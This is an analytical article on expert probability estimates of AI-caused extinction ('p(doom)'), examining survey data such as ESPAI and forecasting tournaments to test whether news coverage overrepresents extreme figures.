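# Near-certain and near-zero figures in news coverage of AI extinction risk

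## The claim about extreme figures, and what would test it

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Researchers, company heads and commentators have published figures ranging from almost zero to almost 100 percent.

News stories, podcasts and debates about the risk often set someone from one end of that range against someone from the other. The usual pair is Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist at the University of Louisville whose figure is 99 percent or more, and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, whose figure is less than 0.01 percent. TechRadar's April 2024 story *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* used both. The median answer in the main survey of AI researchers is about 5 percent. This difference is the basis for the claim that coverage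 overrepresents the two extremes and so misleads the public about how far experts disagree.

### Where the figures come from

The suspicion that alarming numbers attract attention seems to be as old as the term p(doom). The programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic, apparently introduced the term in May 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and offered attention-seeking as one possible reason.

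Until 2023, mostly AI researchers and users of such forums talked about P(doom). That year OpenAI released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field, began to warn about the dangers of AI. Probabilities soon appeared in headlines. On 3 May 2023 two outlets led with different but accurate figures from the same podcast interview with Paul Christiano, a former head of a safety team at OpenAI. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, used the lower figure, which was for an AI takeover in which many or most humans die. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’*, used the higher figure, which was for a broader idea of doom. Christiano had defined this in writing a few days earlier as humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building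 powerful AI.

Published figures can be compared only roughly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophic risks, which affect about 10 percent of humanity but allow recovery, from existential risks, which don't allow recovery. A p(doom) figure may refer to either. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* notes that many people also give no time span.

By December 2023 the term was familiar enough in the technology industry for general outlets to explain it as slang. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) described it as a score out of 100, and its writer then gave a personal score of "maybe 0.05". On that scale, 0.05 is one chance in 2,000. On the zero-to-one scale in The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries*, it would mean 5 percent, the same as the survey median. A much larger audience met the term in September 2026, when a resignation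 post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

Each of these p(doom) figures is one person's degree of belief, not a measured frequency. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires among many similar houses, but nobody can count the civilisations that built advanced AI and see how many survived. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton, who has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". The Spectator's writer calls the practice "pseudo-scientific".

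Numbers can still be useful because they reveal disagreements that words can conceal. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* gives the example of two people who both call themselves optimistic, though one means a risk below 1 percent and the other a risk below 20 percent. But the precision of some figures is not informative. Reporters have attributed both 99.99 percent and 99.999999 percent to Yampolskiy. The first figure implies that humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of avoiding doom, and the second implies a 1 in 100 million chance. No available evidence could distinguish between these, so it seems best to read both as expressions of near-certainty.

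Speakers and listeners may also understand a number differently. Axios reported that inside an AI lab, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside tend to hear a safety warning, as they would if an aircraft maker announced the same odds of disaster for its next plane.

### What a pair of extremes leaves out

An invented example shows what is at stake in the choice of figures. Suppose that ten researchers give the following estimates, in percent:

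0.01, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 99

The median is the middle value once the answers are in order. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, or 5 percent. The mean is the sum of the answers, 153.01, divided by 10, or about 15.3 percent. Most of the gap comes from one person's answer of 99 percent. Without it, the mean falls to about 6 percent and the median stays at 5 percent.

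Writers do not always distinguish the mean from the median. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called the survey median of 5 percent an "average estimate", which many readers will take to be the mean. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, ranks machine learning researchers by their mean and adds the medians of 5 to 10 percent in brackets. Either measure is legitimate if the writer names it, but in a group like the invented one, the mean is about three times the median, and only the median describes a typical member.

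Suppose a news story accurately quotes only the highest and lowest answers, 99 and 0.01 percent. The reader learns nothing about the eight people who answered between 1 and 20 percent, and might well guess that typical opinion is around 50 percent, though nobody in the group gave an answer close to that.

The same two quotations would fit a very different group, in which five people answer 0.01 and five answer 99. Opinion in that group is bimodal, with two separate peaks and few or no people between them. A reader who sees only the two extreme answers cannot tell which kind of group the story is about. The extremes also depend on how many people answer. Among several thousand respondents, somebody will probably choose a number close to zero and somebody else a number close to 100, whatever the others think.

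### Three separate questions

Counting extreme figures requires fixed categories. A near-certain figure is a stated probability of 90 percent or more, a near-zero figure is one below 1 percent, and any other figure is a middle figure. The invented group contains one near-certain figure, one near-zero figure and eight middle figures. The middle category is wide enough to include an estimate of 80 percent, even though that is far above most researchers' estimates.

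Flat dismissals without a number should be counted separately, because turning them into zeros can misstate what the person said. Bove, for example, quoted LeCun as calling one scenario "utterly impossible", but that scenario was AI developing dangerous and uncontrollable abilities overnight, which is only one of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a LessWrong post, made much the same point and asked whether LeCun had ever said on the record that the risk was even below 0.1 percent. TechRadar later attributed a figure of less than 0.01 percent to LeCun. Instead of a figure, Axios's 2026 explainer quoted LeCun as saying that doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

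The claim has three parts, each of which needs its own evidence: what researchers estimate, what news coverage shows, and what audiences conclude.

The main survey of what researchers estimate is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its questions cover extinction-level outcomes, meaning human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. A large survey can show how many people give each answer, and so whether opinion has one peak or two. Smaller expert panels are less useful for that, but their members can be questioned at length, which may help explain why they disagree. If researchers' estimates did cluster near zero and near 100 percent, a story that paired the two ends would give a fair picture of the field, and there would be little reason to criticize it.

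A content analysis could test whether news coverage overrepresents extreme figures. Researchers would take a defined sample of news items, sort them into categories by written rules, and count the results. They would then compare the share of extreme figures in the news with the share among experts. In the invented group, 2 of 10 estimates (20 percent) are near-certain or near-zero. If half of the figures in a sample of stories were extreme, coverage of that group would overrepresent the extremes by a factor of 2.5. The sample would also have to include stories about extinction risk that give no figure, since extreme figures might be common among stories with numbers and still rare in coverage as a whole.

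Individual news stories are much weaker evidence on this point. They can show that the pairing occurs and how reporters present it, including whether they mention anyone in between, but not how often it occurs. This is because a search for Yampolskiy's name will find many near-certain figures, while a search for Hinton's will find many figures of 10 or 20 percent.

What audiences conclude is a separate question, because readers might discount both extremes or forget the numbers. The relevant measure is perceived expert disagreement, which is how divided an audience believes experts are. Researchers can study it with experiments that randomly assign people to read different versions of a story. One version might present two opposing experts, while another adds a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence on how many experts hold each view. The researchers then ask every reader how divided the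 experts are. Much of this work concerns false balance, the practice of giving two positions similar space when many more experts support one of them. Polls can record what the public believes about AI risk, but they cannot easily separate the effect of news coverage from that of films, politics or personal experience with AI.

A true statement about the range of opinion can still give a false impression of how many people hold each view. Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about as much as two people can, so a reader who concludes that expert opinion ranges very widely is right. The reader is wrong only if they also infer that experts divide into two camps of similar size, or that hardly any hold views in between. Researchers who asked readers only whether experts disagree could not tell which of these conclusions the readers had drawn.

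### The choice of comparison group

Whether coverage overrepresents the extremes also depends on who counts as an expert. AI researchers in general are the most natural default, because surveys can sample them whether or not they have spoken in public. According to IT Brew, ESPAI's 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all researchers with peer-reviewed publications. The Conversation reports that surveys of this kind give a median estimate of about 5 percent for extinction-level outcomes this century.

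Critics dispute this benchmark from both directions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some AI researchers said the survey leaned towards alarm. They objected to how it framed its questions and to AI Impacts' funding from organisations that promote effective altruism, a philosophical movement with a reputation for pessimism about AI. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Why do AI researchers rate the probability of doom so low?* argued instead that researchers' estimates are too low because of selection effects and a vested interest in building advanced AI. The same contributor granted that selection also explains some of the high estimates among people who work on AI safety.

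Those safety specialists are a second possible basis for comparison, since they study the question for a living, and many of them give much higher numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, at 70 percent and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, at more than 80 percent. The site accompanies a book that argues for near-certain doom, so its selection is hardly neutral. Techopedia cites an internal survey whose respondents put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 80 percent, but staff of one organisation may well share an outlook that led them to work there. A headline figure of 80 percent is close to these estimates but far above the ESPAI median.

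Public figures are a third group, and they are the people reporters mostly quote. A company head's estimate can be newsworthy even if few researchers share it. PauseAI's list ranks 22 named people, with Yampolskiy at the top and LeCun at the bottom. A reporter who took the first and last names would get the usual pair without intending to mislead. The group is a flawed basis for comparison because it includes only people who have given a number in public, and some of them have a commercial stake in the answer. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks those who lead or co-founded companies that build the most advanced AI systems as having a conflict of interest.

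The choice of group matters little for the usual pair, because Yampolskiy's figure is higher than is typical in any of the three groups and LeCun's is lower. It matters more for stories that quote figures of 50 to 80 percent, which are unusual among AI researchers in general but not among safety specialists.

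## Large surveys of AI researchers

ESPAI appears to be the largest survey to have asked AI researchers for the probability of an extinction-level outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, describes the survey's 2023 round. A January 2024 preprint with the same title (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) includes some statistics that the journal article leaves out.

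### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 round

AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. In October 2023, 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15 percent. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress", did not mention risk, and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

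No respondent saw every question. The survey software assigned many questions at random, so the people who answered any one of these should resemble the whole sample. About half the respondents received the first of three questions on extinction, and about a quarter received each of the other two. Almost everyone also answered a question about whether advanced AI would be good or bad for humanity in the long run.

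### The answers on extinction

All three extinction questions begin "What probability do you put on" and concern an extinction-level outcome. The first is about "future AI advances causing" such an outcome, with no time limit. The second gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third repeats the first and adds "within the next 100 years".

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Share answering 10% or more |
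|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2% | 41% |

The journal article's text describes the last column's figures as the share of people who answered more than 10 percent, but its chart labels them "10% or higher". The chart must be right about the second question, because the median answer could not be 10 percent if 51 percent of people had answered more than that.

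A minority of high answers raises the means to roughly two to three times the medians, as in the invented group of ten. A report that researchers put the risk at "16 percent on average" would be accurate, but about half of the respondents to that question gave 5 percent or less.

A change in wording was enough to move the median answer in these results from 5 to 10 percent. The second question asked about losing control of AI systems, which is only one of the ways AI advances might cause an extinction-level outcome. That event cannot be more probable than the broader one in the first question, yet the group asked about it gave the higher median. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large between random groups of this size, and the 2022 round had the same two medians. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

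A separate question asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. AI Impacts defined this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent. Fifty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least 5 percent, and 38 percent gave it at least 10 percent.

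Grace and colleagues found that 64 percent of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Overall, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good outcome. Many researchers seem to think that AI will probably turn out well but has a 1 in 20 chance of ending in catastrophe, a position that has no obvious place in a debate between an optimist and a pessimist.

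Researchers do differ widely, however. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues report the interquartile range for each extinction question, which is the width of the range covered by the middle half of the answers. It was 19 percentage points for the first question, 29 for the second and 19.9 for the third. They don't report the quartiles themselves, but since people mostly answer in round numbers, the quartiles were most likely 1 and 20 percent, 1 and 30 percent, and 0.1 and 20 percent. If so, even the middle half of the answers to the first question covered a twentyfold range.

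The typical answer has changed little over time or between groups. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although ChatGPT was released and much public argument took place between the last two rounds. The mean fell from 14 to 9 percent between 2022 and 2023. On the extinction questions, researchers in industry and in universities both had a median of 5 percent. The median was 10 percent among people with a first degree from Asia, and 5 percent among those with one from Europe or North America. People who had thought a lot about the question had a median of 9 percent. Discussing a similar comparison, Grace and colleagues point out that thinking more about a topic may improve a person's estimate, but that worried people may also think about it more.

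### How common near-certain and near-zero answers can be

The journal article does not state how many respondents gave near-certain or near-zero figures, though AI Impacts has made the anonymised answers public. The published averages put an upper limit on how many respondents could have given near-certain figures.

On the question about extremely bad outcomes, let x be the share of respondents who answered 90 percent or more. The mean answer was 9 percent. For a given mean, x is largest when everyone gives the lowest answer that the published shares allow:

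- 42 percent of respondents answered below 5, so the lowest they could have given is 0.
- 20 percent (58 minus 38) answered at least 5 but less than 10, so their lowest is 5.
- 38 percent, minus x, answered at least 10 but less than 90, so their lowest is 10.
- The remaining share, x, answered at least 90.

The lowest possible mean is therefore:

(0.42 × 0) + (0.20 × 5) + ((0.38 − x) × 10) + (x × 90) = 4.8 + 80x

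The lowest possible mean, 4.8 + 80x, cannot exceed the actual mean of 9, so x is at most 0.0525. No more than about 5 percent of respondents can therefore have given a near-certain figure. The preprint also reports that one in ten respondents answered 25 percent or more. This raises the lowest possible mean to 6.3 + 65x and lowers the ceiling to about 4 percent.

The first extinction question had a higher mean, 16.2 percent, so more respondents could have given very high answers. Suppose a share x answered 90 percent or more. Since 47 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more, the mean must be at least 4.7 + 80x, even if everyone else answered 0. This means x is at most 11.5 / 80, or about 14 percent.

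The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the mean, gives a tighter limit. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of answers at least d above the mean is no more than s² / (s² + d²), where s is the standard deviation. Here s is 23 and d is 90 minus the mean of 16.2, or 73.8, so the limit is 529 / (529 + 5,446), or about 9 percent. The same formula gives about 12 percent for the question on loss of control and 8 percent for the one with a 100-year time limit.

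These are upper limits, and the true shares are almost certainly lower. The share on the first question could reach 9 percent only if everyone who did not give a near-certain figure gave the same answer, and they plainly did not.

The published figures are less precise about the low end. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, at most 36 percent of respondents could have answered exactly zero, because 64 percent gave some chance to both extremes. At most 42 percent could have answered below 1 percent, because 58 percent answered 5 percent or more. The interquartile ranges suggest that many respondents did give near-zero figures. If the lower quartile on the 100-year question was 0.1 percent, at least a quarter of those asked answered 0.1 percent or less.

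A near-zero figure probably represents the view of a sizeable minority of AI researchers, while a near-certain figure represents that of a small minority. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent is more extreme than many answers in the near-zero group, but many other researchers also give figures below 1 percent, and far fewer give figures above 90 percent, as Yampolskiy does. A story that gives the two men equal space therefore distorts the balance of opinion mainly by making near-certainty look more common than it is.

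A reporter who drew two people at random from those who answered the first extinction question would rarely get one near-certain figure and one near-zero figure. At most 9 percent of that group gave a near-certain figure, and at most half gave a near-zero one, since the median was 5 percent. The chance of drawing one of each is therefore at most 2 × 0.09 × 0.5, or 9 percent. If a quarter of the group gave near-zero figures, the chance falls to at most 4.5 percent. Reporters don't choose interviewees at random, and they have good reasons to want contrasting views, but they should not present such an unlikely pairing as a sample of the field.

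### Objections to the survey

These conclusions depend on the quality of the survey, which has prominent critics. Katja Grace, who leads it, replied to many of their objections in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected in Scientific American that many of the questions were leading because they were written from the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk. The objection has some merit. The question on long-run outcomes requires respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which some researchers doubt. The three extinction questions do not include that assumption, but they describe a catastrophe without mentioning any alternative outcome.

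Nearly all respondents answered both types of question, which allows a rough test of whether the format affects the answers. The mean for the worst outcome was 9 percent when respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, two of them good, and between 14 and 19 percent when they saw only the catastrophe. The questions differ in other ways too, but asking about extinction alone probably raises some people's answers. The median was 5 percent on three of the four questions, so this effect is mostly confined to the higher answers. This is a good reason to rely on the medians and to take the lower ceiling on near-certain figures (4 to 5 percent) at least as seriously as the higher one.

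A second objection is self-selection, since people who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend a quarter of an hour answering questions about it. Grace grants that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3 percent of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" (the survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this"). The median probability of an extinction-level outcome in this group was 5 percent, the same as in the whole sample, and enthusiasts cannot have caused that result because the group excludes them.

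It is still unclear how researchers who declined the survey in protest would have answered. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 did so, and 2 of them mentioned, among other motives, wanting to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Based on this limited evidence, Grace considers it possible but unlikely that about 10 percent of non-respondents refuse because of their opinions.

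If a tenth of the 85 percent who did not respond in 2023 were refusers who would all have answered zero, they would make up 8.5 percent of all researchers. If the other non-respondents resembled the people who took part, the true median would then be about 45 percent of the way up the list of actual answers, ranked from lowest to highest. According to AI Impacts, that answer is still 5 percent. Only a much larger boycott, or a large hidden difference between those who had time for the survey and those who did not, would change the median substantially.

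Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents using public information. People in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Among respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59 percent gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 percent or more, compared with 58 percent of all respondents and 48 percent of those who had spent at least 20 years in their field.

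Only about a quarter of respondents answered the 100-year question because the survey randomly assigned it to only about a quarter of them. Some critics believed that many people had skipped the extinction questions or quit the survey when they saw them, apparently because they misread this random assignment. On average, 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end.

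A third criticism is that the numbers are guesses with no model behind them. Grace largely accepts this and says readers should treat them as rough estimates. The survey contains good evidence that the answers are unreliable. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Grace responds that policy always depends on guesses about the future, and that even uncertain answers disprove the old assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

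The criticism matters less for judging news coverage than for judging the risk, because the question here is what researchers believe, even if those beliefs are poorly founded. If most researchers guess around 5 percent, a story implying that they are split between 0 and 99 percent misdescribes them.

Some ESPAI respondents might have typed a small number to mean "almost impossible". In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when they were first shown the odds of other unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who had a tiny fraction of a percent in mind but felt obliged to enter a whole number would have typed 0 or 1, not 5. She thinks many of the 0s and 1s may stand for such fractions. If so, the near-zero group is larger than a count of answers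 below 1 percent suggests, but the median is unchanged.

Grace also acknowledges that the questions combine extinction with other permanent disasters, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. The survey therefore doesn't support headlines that report a 5 percent chance of human extinction.

Critics have also questioned the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Both have supported work on existential risk. Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. This reply is reasonable, but the survey's design is a better defence than the motives behind it, because anyone can read the questions and reanalyse the answers.

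Two surveys by other teams gave broadly similar results, with somewhat less alarm, and neither suggests that near-certainty is common. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which Baobao Zhang and colleagues questioned 524 researchers who had published at two of the same conferences. The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 2 percent chance. In a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36 percent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

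### What researchers worry about most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, social scientists at University College London, reject the use of probabilities altogether. They argue that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that its questions reveal little about how varied or uncertain their views are. The second criticism seems overstated, since ESPAI's results show a wide spread of answers and many respondents who consider opposite outcomes possible. But asking for a probability does prevent respondents from saying they care more about something else.

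In June and July 2024 the London team emailed 99,516 researchers with papers on the preprint server arXiv and analysed 4,260 responses. The team asked the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and a researcher sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent of the answers. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent).

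The 3 percent figure is the share of answers that mentioned existential risk, not the share of researchers who take extinction seriously. No worry dominated the answers, and the most common was only about three times as frequent as existential risk. The team used a separate category for "alignment and control", which means ensuring that AI systems follow human values and stay under human control, and 4.0 percent of answers fell into it. An answer about people losing control of advanced AI could have been placed in either category. Because an answer could receive up to three codes, some may have been counted in both, so the two categories together cover at most 7.4 percent of answers.

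More importantly, a person's greatest worry is weak evidence of their p(doom). A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent might well name misinformation as their greatest worry, because they are certain that AI is already spreading it. Another who puts the chance at only 1 percent might name catastrophe, because so much would be lost. Only the second researcher would count towards the 3 percent, despite having the lower p(doom).

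ESPAI's results show that the two kinds of answer are compatible. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts also asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent calling for "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who chose "extreme". On another question, 55 percent said people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. The same pool of respondents gave a median of 5 percent for an extinction-level outcome. Many AI researchers apparently think that the risk is real, that the public misunderstands it, and that other problems deserve more attention at present.

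O'Donovan and colleagues cite another large survey with broadly similar results. Luye Bao and colleagues grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, at 40.9 percent, saw both as high.

The London survey also gives some support to Dietterich's objection. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. The team did not define the term, so the result only roughly indicates how many researchers would reject ESPAI's assumption about high-level machine intelligence. Five percent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not.

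The London survey is larger than ESPAI but had a much lower response rate. The London team reports 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4 percent, which matches the 4,260 responses in the analysis. Counting only people who finished, which is the most comparable basis, the rates were about 5 percent for the London survey and 14 percent for ESPAI. The London team offered no payment and acknowledges that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to reply. It also sampled more widely, including social scientists who study AI and researchers who apply it in other fields. Some of the difference between the two surveys' results may therefore come from who answered.

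O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices dominate public debate, which tends to highlight extreme promises and threats. Their survey can't establish this because it measured researchers' opinions, not news content. It better supports a related complaint, that extinction may get more attention than researchers would give it. A newspaper that quoted only people with estimates near the median could still face this complaint if it wrote about little besides extinction.

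### Newer surveys

All of these numbers are at least two years old, and AI has advanced a great deal in that time. AI Impacts ran a fourth round of ESPAI in 2024, but in October 2025 its page still listed the results as "coming soon".

Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, in the online newspaper Digital Journal, 7 November 2026). In the 2023 round of ESPAI, 35 percent said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent preferred faster progress. The two results are worded differently and may come from different groups of researchers, so the size of any change is uncertain.

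The result Sandle reports is a policy preference, not a probability. Someone with a p(doom) of 2 percent might want to slow down because even that seems too high, or because of job losses or cyberattacks. Someone with a p(doom) of 20 percent might oppose a slowdown because they believe less careful developers would take the lead. The result may well mean that researchers have become more worried, but it gives no reason to replace the 5 percent median with another number.

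## Smaller expert panels, and whether experts form two camps

A moderate median can hide a split. If 51 of 100 experts answered 5 percent and the other 49 answered 99 percent, the median would be 5 percent, but quoting one expert from each side would represent the group fairly. ESPAI's averages rule out a split that wide among AI researchers in general, but its respondents answered only a short questionnaire. Two camps might still exist among people who have studied the risk for longer, and several smaller panels offer a way to check.

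### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other threats to humanity. Participants made their own forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and then revised both in teams.

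Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the institute also asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and rewarded those who came closest. It offered further prizes for well-argued reasons.

The main AI question asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". This is narrower than ESPAI's extinction-level outcome, which also covers permanent disempowerment. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

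| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

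The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and for 2030 it was 200 times as high. The superforecasters' median for 2100 is a near-zero figure, so at least half of them answered below 1 percent. Even so, when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

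Even people close to the tournament can mix up its numbers. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the institute's research director recalled the AI medians as 6 and 1 percent, which are the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause.

The experts were not a random sample. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months on an unusual project may be more open to unusual conclusions. If so, more typical AI experts would have differed less from the superforecasters.

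### How little argument changed

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the superforecasters nor the experts had materially changed the other group's views. This suggests that the groups did not disagree only because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. On some questions, the experts' answers moved further apart. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the spread of experts' answers about when advanced AI will arrive widened by 35 percent during the tournament, while the spread of superforecasters' answers narrowed by 38 percent.

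Several participants later blamed the format, in which they argued in written threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates and sometimes waited more than a week for a reply. Karger and colleagues offer another explanation, that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was.

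The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and more intensive discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap.

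This is the closest any of the panels came to two camps, but the institute created the split by recruiting people who disagreed strongly. The project therefore can't show how many experts hold views in between. The concerned group's median was also a middle figure throughout. A typical member of each group would have given a reporter a figure of about 0.1 percent or about 20 percent, respectively.

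Part of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (medians of 90 percent for the sceptics and 88 percent for the concerned group). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a median of 30 percent, and the concerned group 40 percent, for a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being. Forecasts that stop at 2100 therefore make the two sides look further apart than they are on whether AI will eventually do enormous harm.

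The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's short-range predictions with events and finds almost no relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the domain experts gave 8.6 percent. This weakens the case for trusting superforecasters about AI in particular, but it is not evidence that AI will cause extinction, and it does not justify discarding either group's estimates.

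### Why the same answers look both bunched and scattered

Answers varied enormously within each group, which the medians do not show. Among superforecasters who gave a probability above zero for extinction by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. At least a tenth of the superforecasters answered below 0.00002 percent, or 1 in 5 million. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent is not unusual by comparison.

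Whether this looks like wide disagreement depends on the scale. On a one-metre ruler marked from 0 to 100 percent, 10 percent is 10 centimetres from the left end, 0.1 percent is 1 millimetre from it, and 0.0001 percent is a thousandth of a millimetre from it. Every near-zero figure falls within the first centimetre, so the people who gave them appear to agree.

A logarithmic scale gives every tenfold change the same width. The distance from 0.0001 to 0.01 percent is therefore twice the distance from 1 to 10 percent, because it covers two tenfold changes. The superforecasters' estimates, which previously fit within a centimetre, now spread across most of the chart. The range from 50 to 100 percent takes up less than a third of the width of a tenfold change.

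Both charts are accurate. The logarithmic scale better shows how differently people reason about AI, since it takes very different assumptions to reach 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. The ordinary scale is usually better for news coverage, because two experts with those estimates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and both would probably tell a reporter that AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

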